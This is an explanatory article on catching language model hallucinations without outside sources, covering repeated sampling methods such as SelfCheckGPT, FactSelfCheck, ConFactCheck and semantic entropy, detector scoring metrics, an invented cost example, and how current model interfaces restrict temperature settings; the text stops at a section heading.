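# Managing language model hallucinations without checking outside sources: repeated sampling, human review and reviewer fatigue

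## Hallucinations, and what can be checked without outside sources

A large language model continues the text it receives one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually with some randomness. It does not look facts up unless an operator attaches a search tool. Its output is fluent whether or not it is true, and a fluent but false statement is usually called a hallucination.

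Operators of language models want to catch hallucinations before anyone acts on them. The direct way is to compare each statement with an outside source. Without one, an operator can still ask the model the same question again and have people review its answers. The practical question is how well these two methods work, alone or together.

### False statements and unsupported ones

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or that its source material does not support. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* covers only the first of these two faults, as it describes hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". The survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), *Large Language Models Hallucination*, covers both.

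A model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia has made a false statement about the world. The second fault is a departure from a source document. If a user asks for a summary of a contract and the summary mentions a penalty clause that the contract lacks, that clause is a hallucination even if the parties agreed to it elsewhere. Alansari and Luqman give a milder case, in which a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may well be true, but the source text does not contain it. A summary can also match its source and still be false, because it repeats a mistake in the document.

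Researchers call the first fault a failure of factuality and the second a failure of faithfulness. They also use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", which are less helpful because their meanings vary between authors. Alansari and Luqman call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source document and extrinsic if it adds something the document does not contain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "intrinsic" for contradictions of the user's prompt and "extrinsic" for contradictions of the training data or external reality.

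### Checking against outside evidence

An external evidence check compares a model's claim with a document, database or search result from outside the model. It has three steps:

1. Software, often a second language model, splits the answer into single claims, since one sentence can hold a correct date and a wrong name.
2. For each claim it fetches a source, by running a search, querying a database or finding the relevant passage in a supplied document.
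3. It compares the two and records whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or is silent.

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives an example from banking. A model's output gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25%. The system retrieves the central bank's latest figure, 5.00%, and flags the sentence.

When checking whether a summary matches its document, the second step takes almost no work, because the document is already in the prompt. Statements about the world are harder to check. The fact may be unrecorded, too recent to appear in any source, or stored in a file the checking system isn't allowed to open. A claim about a named customer may be too confidential to send to a search engine. Even when a source exists, it may be out of date, and if it doesn't mention the claim, it neither confirms nor refutes it.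 Alansari and Luqman describe methods that rely on outside sources as "extremely sensitive to the quality of external knowledge".

The other obstacle is time, because a ten-sentence answer contains at least ten claims and each needs its own search and comparison. This hardly matters for a report due tomorrow, but when a customer is waiting in a chat window, there may be time to check only one or two claims that look important, or none at all.

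### Why models guess, and how often

Kalai and colleagues, whose preprint of September 2025 appeared in revised form in *Nature* in April 2026, trace hallucination to both stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns the distribution of language from a large body of text. They prove that the model's rate of erroneous output is at least roughly twice its error rate at an easier task, sorting given statements into valid and erroneous. Sorting fails for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from people's names. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all the data was true. The second stage, post-training, could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this by awarding one point for a correct answer and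 none for either an error or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the work, co-author Vempala proposes scoring errors below zero. With a penalty of one full point, guessing would improve the expected score only when the model was more likely right than wrong. Vempala also calls the work "entirely theoretical", and it doesn't predict a hallucination rate for any particular product.

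Hallucination rates come from benchmarks, whose definitions need to be read closely. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience*, tested each model on 6,000 questions across six domains, including law, health and software engineering. A language model agent generated the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, lists the lowest hallucination rates as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

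Those percentages measure how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all the questions it failed to answer correctly. They do not measure the share of its answers that are false. A model can score well by declining nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong. On the first version, the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%.

The same page allows a rough conversion. It also reports a net score, which rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and is zero when the two are equal. If that score is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, then Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, answered about 5% of all questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which puts its wrong answers at about 22% of all questions and its hallucination rate near 70%. So the model that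 knows most is here also a heavy guesser. That pattern is not new: at the benchmark's launch, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, found the highest accuracy, 39%, in Grok 4 and GPT-5, whose hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. (The question sets differ, so the old and new figures do not form a trend line.)

Faithfulness to a supplied document needs a separate test. Vectara, a company that has published a hallucination leaderboard since 2023, gives each model a set of articles to summarize. A detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The detector also makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper on Vectara's work, cites the limits of existing detectors as the reason for a newer method, in which a language model grades with the help of examples annotated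 by people.

Neither kind of benchmark gives the error rate of a particular deployment, because that rate depends on what its users ask. The only way to learn it is to have someone label a random sample of real answers.

### What an operator can see of the model

Without outside sources, the remaining evidence is the model's own behavior, and how much of it the operator can see depends on their access to the model.

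An operator with text-only access can send prompts and read the replies. The operator can send the same prompt again with randomness switched on, where each further answer is called a sample, or reword the question. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model asked for a company's profit in the second quarter of 2024 answers $3.7 billion, then $4.1 billion when the question is reworded. At least one of those figures is false, and the operator can tell this without checking the company's accounts. SelfCheckGPT, the best-known method of this kind, needs only text. An operator can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1. Pesaranghader and Li report that these self-ratings often predict correctness better than chance, though that is a low standard.

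Access to token probabilities adds a number for each word. Take the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", and suppose the model gives "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. The entropy of that distribution, a measure of its spread, is

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

The entropy would be about 0.4 if one word had a probability of 0.9, and zero if one word had all of it. High entropy at the word that carries the fact is a warning sign, but it can be a false alarm, since a model that splits its probability between "raise" and "increase" is uncertain only about wording. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, avoids this problem but requires several samples. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded, can read the probabilities directly, but many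 commercial interfaces withhold the full distribution. Users can instead feed the answer to a separate open model and use its probabilities, though these measure the second model's uncertainty about the text.

The deepest access is to the model's internal states, meaning the activations of its hidden layers and the attention weights that govern how it draws on earlier words. Pesaranghader and Li cite research in which attention patterns in certain layers strongly indicated, before the answer appeared, that the model would fabricate. Reading these states requires running the model on one's own machines or working for the company that runs it.

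At all three levels, the signal reflects the model's uncertainty. But a model can be certain and wrong, and when it makes the same false claim in all or nearly all samples (a repeated error), asking again doesn't reveal the mistake.

Repeated samples can be used for a consistency check or for majority voting, which are easy to confuse. A consistency check takes one answer and flags any claim in it that the other samples contradict or fail to support. Majority voting draws several answers and keeps the most common one. Suppose the answer under test puts a profit at $3.7 billion, and four further samples give 3.7, 3.7, 4.1 and 3.9. Majority voting returns $3.7 billion and discards the disagreement. A consistency check records that half of the other samples contradict the figure, and the operator decides whether that is too many. Voting also needs answers short enough to match, because five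 biographies of the same person will all differ. Confusingly, the two methods share the name "self-consistency" in the literature, and Alansari and Luqman list it both among the ways to detect hallucinations and among the ways to reduce them.

Two small trials by Kalai and colleagues show how consistency checks and voting differ. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. A consistency check would flag any of these answers, while voting would have no most common answer to return. They then asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The word has one, but in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, so voting would have returned a wrong answer either way.

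### How to score a detector

Whatever signal a detector uses, the operator needs to know how many errors it finds and how many correct answers it flags. For example, if 5 of 100 answers are wrong, a detector might flag 4 of those 5 along with 10 of the 95 correct ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Passed | 1 | 85 | 86 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

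Prevalence is the share of the items under review that contain an error, here 5%. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags, here 4 of 5, or 80%. The equivalent for a human reviewer is the catch rate, the share of faulty items that the reviewer notices and corrects or stops. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are in fact wrong, here 4 of 14, or 29%. Overall accuracy is useless here because this detector classifies 89 of the 100 answers correctly, while a detector that never flagged anything would classify 95 correctly.

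The precision of a detector depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and falsely flags 10 of every 95 correct ones. If 20 of 100 answers were wrong, about two in three of its flags would be right, but if only one were wrong, about one in fourteen would be. A precision figure from a test set with many errors is therefore a poor guide to precision in a deployment where errors are rare.

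Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an answer is flagged. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a detector scores a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 5 wrong and 95 right answers above form 475 pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so an AUROC of 0.8 would mean the detector ranks 380 of them correctly.

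AUROC does not depend on prevalence, which makes it convenient for research but a little risky for planning. If the detector in the table produced only its two verdicts, and ties counted as half, its AUROC would be about 0.85, which seems good, but ten of its fourteen flags would still be false alarms.

### An example deployment

Costs and error counts are easier to interpret when they refer to one case. The deployment below is invented, and every figure in the middle column is an assumption.

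| Quantity | Assumed value | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 10,000 answers a day | |
| Prompt | 1,000 tokens | 10 million prompt tokens a day |
| Answer | 300 tokens in ten sentences | 3 million answer tokens and 100,000 sentences a day |
| Faulty answers | 5% | 500 a day |
| Repeated errors | 40% of the faulty answers | 200 a day, leaving 300 of other kinds |
| Human review | two minutes per answer at $40 an hour | $1.33 per answer read |
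| Loss | $50 per error that escapes | $25,000 a day with no checking at all |

The 5% error rate is close to the share of wrong answers calculated above for Gemini 4 Carbon, but that benchmark uses deliberately hard questions, and the rate in a real deployment could be much higher or lower. The 40% share of errors that repeat across samples is the least certain entry, and it matters a great deal. A consistency check passes repeated errors by definition, so in this deployment it can flag at most 300 of the 500 faulty answers, a sensitivity of 60%. The detector in the earlier table has a sensitivity of 80%, so it would need another signal besides consistency.

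The $50 is an average over mistakes that vary widely in severity. A customer given the wrong opening time loses an hour, but a single chatbot answer that misstates the limit of an insurance policy, one of the dangers Pesaranghader and Li name, could cost thousands of dollars.

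## How SelfCheckGPT scores an answer by sampling it again

A consistency check must score how much samples disagree so that an operator can decide what to flag. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) proposed the procedure that later researchers build on and compare their own methods against. They reasoned that a model will keep repeating a fact it has learned, whereas an invented detail will tend to change from one answer to the next.

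### From one answer to a score for each sentence

The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator sends the prompt with the temperature set to 0. The reply is the main answer, the one under test.
2. The operator sends the same prompt 20 more times with the temperature set to 1 and keeps the replies as samples.
3. Software splits the main answer into sentences.
4. A comparison method checks each sentence against each sample, and the average of the 20 results is the sentence's score. It runs from 0, when every sample supports the sentence, to 1, when none does.

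Temperature controls how random the model's output is. The model divides its raw score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, and a high one makes the probabilities more equal. In the earlier sentence about the Bank of Canada, the model gave "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. If those are the values at temperature 1, they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and at 0 the model always picks "raise". The main answer is therefore roughly the model's most likely one, and the samples show what else it might have written.

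Suppose a main answer contains the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932", and the operator has drawn five samples instead of 20. One sample gives 1932, three give other years, and the last leaves out the opening date. Only one sample supports the sentence, so it scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8. All five samples support the next sentence, "It carries a railway", so it scores 0.

The score measures disagreement, so 0.8 does not mean that the sentence has an 80% chance of being false. The sample without a date raised the score as much as each sample with a different date, so a true but rarely mentioned detail can score high. If the bridge in fact carries only a road, the railway sentence is false but still gets the best possible score, because the samples repeat the error.

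### Five ways to compare a sentence with a sample

Manakul and colleagues tried five comparison methods. One uses BERTScore, which measures how similar two sentences are using a language model's numerical representations of their words. For each sentence in the main answer, the software finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages those similarities and subtracts the average from 1. This method can miss a wrong date, because two sentences that differ only in a year get a high similarity score.

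Another method relies on question answering. Software writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and answers each one twice, first by reading the main answer and then by reading a sample. The more often the two choices differ, the higher the score. A cheaper method builds an n-gram model, which is a simple table of how often words or short word sequences occur, from the samples. A sentence scores high if it contains words that the samples rarely use. (Unlike the others, this score has no upper limit of 1.)

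The two most accurate methods judge meaning more directly. An entailment model is a fairly small language model trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The software gives it a sample and a sentence from the main answer, ignores the "neither" output, and converts the raw scores for "implies" (z_e) and "contradicts" (z_c) into a probability of contradiction. For sample n this is

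P_n = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)),

and the sentence's score over N samples is the average,

S = (P_1 + P_2 + … + P_N) / N.

A sample with z_c = 2 and z_e = −1 contributes 0.95. A sample that doesn't mention the matter contributes about 0.5 if its two raw scores are about equal.

The prompt variant asks a general-purpose language model whether the sample supports the sentence, and tells it to answer yes or no. With x_n = 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for any other reply, the score is

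S = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N) / N.

The bridge example uses this version. It penalizes omissions more than the entailment model does, because a sample that leaves out a detail does not support it, so the correct reply is "no".

### The 2023 test on biographies

For their test, Manakul and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 people, whom they picked at random from the longest 20% of articles in a set of Wikipedia biographies. Human annotators labeled all 1,908 sentences as accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate, and found errors in 1,392, or 73%.

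The main results use the AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is another name for sensitivity, the share of errors caught. The curve plots the precision of the flags against recall as the threshold is lowered. A perfect detector has an area of 100 on the scale used here. A detector that flags sentences at random has an area equal to the prevalence of errors, because that is its expected precision at every threshold.

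On these biographies, chance alone therefore gives 72.96. The prompt variant reached 93.42 and the entailment variant 92.50. The prompt variant covered about three quarters of the distance between chance and a perfect score, which is a good result, but not as good as the raw figure of 93 makes it look. The result also comes from a collection in which 73% of the sentences were wrong, and no operator would deploy a model with that error rate.

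Some of the passages were entirely invented, and those are easy to catch. Manakul and colleagues also ran a harder test that left those passages out and counted only serious inaccuracies as errors. The prompt variant scored 53.19 on this test, against about 30 for chance, which is only about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score.

The prompt variant performed similarly on a newer test set, FavaMultiSamples. To build it, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, took 460 answers to varied knowledge questions, written by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, in which annotators had already marked the errors, and drew 20 samples for each. Of the set's 5,660 sentences, 21.7% contain an error. The prompt variant scored 46.91 against 21.70 for chance, again about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score of 100. OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 that wrote some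 of the answers, so Sawczyn and colleagues had to draw those samples from a later version. Some of the disagreement between answers and samples may come from this change of model, which may have lowered the score.

Manakul and colleagues also compared sampling with outside evidence. They averaged the sentence scores of each passage and measured how well these averages correlated with the human labels. With 20 samples, the correlation for the prompt variant was 78.32, where 100 is perfect. When they replaced the samples with a paragraph from the person's Wikipedia article and changed nothing else, the correlation rose to 85.90. One relevant paragraph therefore worked better than 20 samples, and it needed one comparison per sentence instead of 20. Wikipedia is an ideal source for people chosen from Wikipedia, but an operator who has a suitable document should still compare the answer with it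 and use sampling for the claims that no document covers.

### Whole sentences or single facts

A sentence score doesn't show which part of the sentence is wrong. Sawczyn and colleagues illustrate this with a passage about the Bosnian footballer Kenan Hasagić. Its first sentence gives his birth date as 28 April 1988 and describes him as a midfielder for the Bosnian club Željezničar. According to his Wikipedia biography, he was born on 1 February 1980 and is a goalkeeper for Balıkesirspor. SelfCheckGPT gave the sentence a score of 1, the worst possible. FactSelfCheck, their successor to SelfCheckGPT, splits the sentence into facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and scores each fact separately.

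| Fact about Hasagić | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Born on 28 April 1988 | 1.00 | No |
| Current club is Željezničar | 0.85 | No |
| Plays as a midfielder | 0.55 | No |
| Plays in the Bosnian Premier League | 0.45 | No |
| Is a professional footballer | 0.20 | Yes |
| Is Bosnian | 0.00 | Yes |

These scores are more useful to an editor, and they also show how often a false claim can recur. The wrong playing position scored 0.55, which means that nine of the 20 samples supported it. Eleven supported the wrong league, so a rule that flagged only claims without majority support would have missed that error.

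FactSelfCheck has a language model list the people and things in the answer, then the relations between them, then the facts in each sentence. The simplest way to score a fact is to extract facts from the samples as well and count exact matches. A fact that appears in m of N samples scores 1 − m/N. A variant called FactSelfCheck-Text skips extraction from the samples and asks a model whether each sample supports the fact, much as the prompt variant of SelfCheckGPT does for sentences. A third variant asks whether the facts extracted from each sample support the fact being scored.

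FactSelfCheck, which scores individual facts, was better than SelfCheckGPT at finding faulty facts but not at finding faulty sentences. On 5,488 facts from the biographies, which GPT-4o had labeled by comparing them with Wikipedia, it scored 93.41 against 86.18 for SelfCheckGPT. Sawczyn and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was a little uneven, because SelfCheckGPT doesn't score facts and they had to derive fact scores by averaging its sentence scores. When they gave each sentence the score of its worst fact, FactSelfCheck-Text reached 92.45 on the biographies, slightly below the 93.60 they measured for SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant.

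FactSelfCheck-Text caught 3,530 of the 3,705 false facts, or 95%, but flagged 832 of the 1,783 true ones, or 47%. SelfCheckGPT caught nearly as many false facts and flagged 68% of the true ones. If 5% of the facts in a deployment were wrong, only about one in ten flags from a detector with FactSelfCheck-Text's rates would be correct. Sawczyn and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3, which gave the best balance of precision and recall on these error-filled biographies. An operator would need a labeled sample of their own answers to find a better one.

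Knowing which facts are faulty also helps a model correct its answer. Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to correct the biographies from memory. Without hints, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31%. The abstract reports the rise from 23% to 31% as a 35.5% increase, which is correct in relative terms, but 64% of the sentences were still false after the correction.

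Splitting text into facts introduces its own mistakes. The passage on Hasagić includes the claim that he "started his career" at Željezničar, but the software twice recorded this as his current club. In FavaMultiSamples, it found no facts in 6% of the sentences, which then received a default score of 0.5. The method also needs roughly three times as many comparison calls as SelfCheckGPT for a ten-sentence answer.

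Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, replace the repeated samples with specific questions. Their method, ConFactCheck, treats the names, dates and numbers in an answer as its key facts. A small model writes a question about each one, the language model answers it at a low temperature, and a judge model compares the new answer with the original. In their example, the language model first writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked directly for the years, it answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, and ConFactCheck flags the dates.

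If the two answers match, ConFactCheck runs one more test, which requires token probabilities. It checks whether the five most likely tokens at the point where the model restated the fact have nearly equal probabilities. If they do, no token was clearly the most likely, and the method flags the fact despite the match. This test helps a good deal on some datasets, such as WebQA, a set of short factual questions, where it raised the AUC-PR for Llama 3.1 8B from 56 to 66.

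Whether ConFactCheck is more accurate than SelfCheckGPT depends on the task. With the same Llama model, it beat SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant 66 to 54 on WebQA but lost 86 to 92 on the biographies. Its main advantage is that it needs fewer model calls, averaging 3.8 per question on one benchmark where SelfCheckGPT used 20. Choosing key facts carefully seems to matter less than one would expect. When Gupta and colleagues asked about randomly chosen words instead, the scores on three sets of questions changed by no more than two points. The benefit may come mostly from asking a narrow question.

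Some errors attributed to such methods are errors in the benchmark. Gupta and colleagues describe an answer that correctly names the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but dates it to 1952. It was built between 1871 and 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the date, but the benchmark counted this as a false alarm because the answer had named the right building.

### How many samples, and how random

More samples make the score finer and less dependent on luck. With five yes-or-no comparisons, a sentence can have only six different scores. If the model makes a false claim in 80% of its answers, the chance that five samples all support it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the claim then gets a perfect score of 0. With 20 samples, that chance falls to about 1%. But the claim's average score is still only 0.2, so the operator catches it only with a low threshold.

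The first few samples bring most of the benefit. When Sawczyn and colleagues varied the number of samples from 1 to 20 on the biographies, both FactSelfCheck and SelfCheckGPT improved steeply up to five samples and slowly after that, so five is a reasonable starting point.

On FavaMultiSamples, Sawczyn and colleagues found that the AUC-PR for catching errors fell as they added samples. They think this reflects a flaw in the measure rather than worse detection, and they warn that a detector that gives every sentence the same score can have a high AUC-PR. Such a detector has only two points on its precision-recall curve. On this dataset, joining them with a straight line gives an area of (100 + 21.7)/2, or about 61, which is higher than the score of any real method they tested. Using only a few samples produces many tied scores, which could inflate the area in the same way.

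This is also a reason to doubt the top result on that dataset. The exact-match variant of FactSelfCheck led with 48.52, just ahead of SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant. But at recognizing correct sentences, it scored 80.21, barely above the 78.30 expected by chance, while SelfCheckGPT scored 88.39.

There is less evidence on temperature. Sawczyn and colleagues used 1 for FavaMultiSamples to match the biographies. Judging by what the setting does, a temperature that is too low will probably make the samples repeat the main answer, so that every sentence looks well supported. One that is too high will probably make the model vary facts it usually gets right, causing more false alarms. An operator can check for both problems by sampling responses to a few dozen questions with known answers.

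### Which model makes the comparison

The samples have to come from the model under test, but any competent model can compare them. Manakul and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the prompt variant. When Sawczyn and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B instead, the score on the biographies rose from 93.42 to 93.60. A longer prompt with examples and room for reasoning scored 93.38, so the added detail didn't help. Much smaller models did almost as well in tests by Gupta and colleagues, with Llama 3.1 8B scoring 92 and Qwen2.5 7B scoring 90. An operator can therefore check an expensive commercial model with a small open one.

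The entailment model is smaller still and runs on the operator's own machine. It scored within about a point of the prompt variant on the biographies. Its score fell to 32.58 on the more varied answers of FavaMultiSamples, compared with 46.91 for the prompt variant and 21.70 for chance. It may be good enough for plain biographical prose, but an operator whose answers include lists, instructions or mixed subjects should test it on real output before relying on it.

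### What current interfaces allow

SelfCheckGPT requires the operator to set the temperature, first to 0 and then to 1, which is no longer possible on several leading commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, a related setting called top_p and any request for token probabilities unless the model's reasoning effort is "none", meaning that it answers without reasoning first. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so users of those two models cannot change the temperature or read token probabilities.

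Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5 describes a similar limit. The interface returns an error if a request sets temperature, top_p or top_k (another sampling control) to a non-default value. The same rule already applied to Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenRouter, a gateway through which developers can reach Claude Opus 4.7, ignores the three settings for this model and processes the request anyway, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A SelfCheckGPT script would run there without an error message to alert the developer that the main answer and all the samples came from the same default setting.

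Operators of these models can still send a prompt several times and compare the replies, because the scoring formulas use only text. They should first confirm that the replies vary, since they cannot raise the temperature if the samples are nearly identical. The main answer will also be a random draw, like the samples, rather than the model's most likely answer, so it will more often contain a detail that the samples lack. This is not a problem if the user receives that same answer, because the check should flag unusual details.

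Operators can't run ConFactCheck's probability test on such models, but they can still use its specific questions. Gupta and colleagues suggest taking the missing probabilities from an open model. Operators who host an open-weight model themselves avoid all these restrictions. Sawczyn and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on a single server with two Nvidia H100 processors.

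## Measuring disagreement by meaning, and how the available signals compare

SelfCheckGPT compares one answer with a set of samples. Semantic entropy uses the same kind of samples but ignores that answer and measures how much the samples vary in meaning. Both need several extra answers per prompt, so it also helps operators to know how they compare with signals that need only one answer.

### How semantic entropy works

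The calculation has three steps:

1. The operator draws several samples.
2. An entailment model compares the answers in pairs, and software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Software works out each group's share of the answers and computes the entropy of those shares.

For K groups with shares p_1 to p_K, the entropy is

H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + … + p_K ln p_K).

Suppose an operator asks a model ten times when a bridge opened. Six answers mean 1932, three mean 1935 and one means 1923. Then

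H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers agree, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. If no two agree, it reaches its maximum for ten answers, ln 10, or about 2.30. Differences in wording have no effect, because "1932" and "It opened in 1932" imply each other and fall into one group.

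The test runs in both directions because one answer can entail another without the reverse being true. For example, "It opened in March 1932" entails "It opened in 1932", but not vice versa, so the two answers form separate groups. An extra detail can therefore raise the entropy even when the answers don't conflict.

Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, so a user who received the outlier, 1923, would see the same 0.90 as a user who received 1932. A consistency check would separate the two answers, since only one of the ten samples supports 1923 while six support 1932. Semantic entropy is therefore better suited to deciding whether a model should answer a question, and a consistency check to deciding whether to trust a particular answer. Semantic entropy also works poorly on long answers. Two biographies of the same person will almost never imply each other, so each would form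 its own group unless the operator first splits the text into claims and asks about each one.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed the measure in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal published a test of it in *Nature* in 2024. According to *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the test used Llama, Falcon and Mistral models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five collections of questions: biomedical questions, trivia, open-domain factual questions, questions about short passages, and arithmetic word problems. Those models are now several generations old, so operators should give more weight to tests on newer ones.

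### Why a few samples understate the spread

Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and eight other answers 5% of the time each. The entropy of that distribution is about 1.5. Five samples will include fewer than three of the nine meanings on average, and there is about an 8% chance that all five will agree, which would give an entropy of zero.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from a small catch, and language model researchers have borrowed their solution. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next sample will have a new meaning is the share of samples whose meaning appears exactly once. In the bridge example, one answer in ten has a meaning that no other answer shares, so the estimated probability of a new meaning is 0.1, and the meanings already observed have an estimated total probability of 0.9.

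A corrected entropy uses this estimate to multiply each group's share by 0.9, which leaves room for the unseen meanings. It then divides each term of the sum by 1 − (1 − p)^10, the probability that ten draws would include a meaning with adjusted share p at least once. This gives rare meanings more weight. The correction raises the entropy of the bridge example from 0.90 to about 1.06. If all ten answers agree, no meaning appears exactly once, and the corrected entropy is still zero.

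Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, combine a refined Good–Turing estimate with a second count of meanings. In this second count, each answer is a point in a network, and the strength of the link between two points is the probability that the answers imply each other. From the network, software computes a matrix called the normalized Laplacian, whose eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_n describe how the points cluster, and then the sum

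e^(−βλ_1) + … + e^(−βλ_n),

where β is a constant. Every group of answers with no link to the rest contributes an eigenvalue of zero, which adds exactly 1, and the other eigenvalues add less. The sum is therefore a soft count of meanings that also reflects partial overlaps. When the samples seem to cover most meanings, the method, called SHADE, takes a weighted average of the two counts. When they seem to cover few, it uses a formula that stays close to the larger count.

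Pan and colleagues compared each estimate with the number of meanings in 100 samples. With five samples, a plain count was off by 4.18 meanings on average, and SHADE by 2.86. SHADE's smaller error helped only a little in finding wrong answers. With five samples, SHADE's average AUROC over four sets of questions was 0.694, compared with 0.671 for uncorrected entropy. With ten, SHADE stayed at 0.694 while uncorrected entropy rose to 0.705, so an operator who can draw ten samples has little reason to use the correction.

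The corrections did even less in a test on a commercial model. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) drew ten or more answers per question from GPT-5.4 on seven datasets. Standard semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62, and two earlier corrections for unseen meanings raised them by at most about 0.01. Often there was nothing to correct, because all the samples fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations, depending on the dataset.

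Some of those single groups may be artifacts of the grouping method. Pawar and colleagues turned each answer into a vector of numbers with an embedding model and grouped answers whose vectors passed a similarity threshold, set between 0.80 and 0.95, instead of testing for two-way entailment. Two financial summaries that differ in one figure could easily end up in the same group.

Von Neumann entropy avoids the threshold by using graded similarities. In its simplest form, software puts the similarities between all n answers in a table, divides the table by n, and computes the entropy of its eigenvalues. If answers are either identical or completely different in meaning, the eigenvalues equal the share of answers in each group, and the result matches semantic entropy. If two answers have a similarity of 0.95, the eigenvalues are 0.975 and 0.025, and the entropy is about 0.12. A threshold of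 0.90 would have grouped the two answers together and given zero. Von Neumann entropy scored 0.750 on GPT-5.4's financial summaries, compared with 0.492 for standard semantic entropy, and 0.774 on amounts read from handwritten checks, compared with 0.500, so the samples did differ in ways the hard grouping had hidden. But the advantage depends on the model, because von Neumann entropy scored only 0.468 on the same kind of summaries from GPT-4.1-mini.

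### Signals that need only one answer

The simplest alternative is stated confidence. Li and colleagues tested a version in which the model sees the question and its own answer and must reply with a number between 0 and 1. The risk score is 1 minus that number. This method requires only text access and a few extra tokens.

Perplexity uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. For an answer of T tokens with probabilities p_1 to p_T,

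perplexity = exp(−(ln p_1 + … + ln p_T)/T).

If every token in an answer has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If one token instead has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity rises to 1.92 in a four-token answer but only to 1.20 in a thirty-token answer. Perplexity is therefore more likely to reveal a doubtful fact in a short answer than in a long one.

Self-evaluation also shows the model its own answer, then asks whether that answer is correct. The risk score is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to "correct". Unlike stated confidence, this score comes from the token probabilities. If those are unavailable, the operator can still use the model's verdict, but the score then has only two possible values.

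The fourth kind of signal comes from the model's internal states. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations of a hidden layer as input and predicts whether the answer is wrong. SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, is a supervised probe, so it learns from answers already labeled right or wrong. Li and colleagues used a version that is a neural network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. It adds almost no time per answer, but an operator needs the labels and direct access to the model.

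### OpenHalDet: 16 detectors on the same answers

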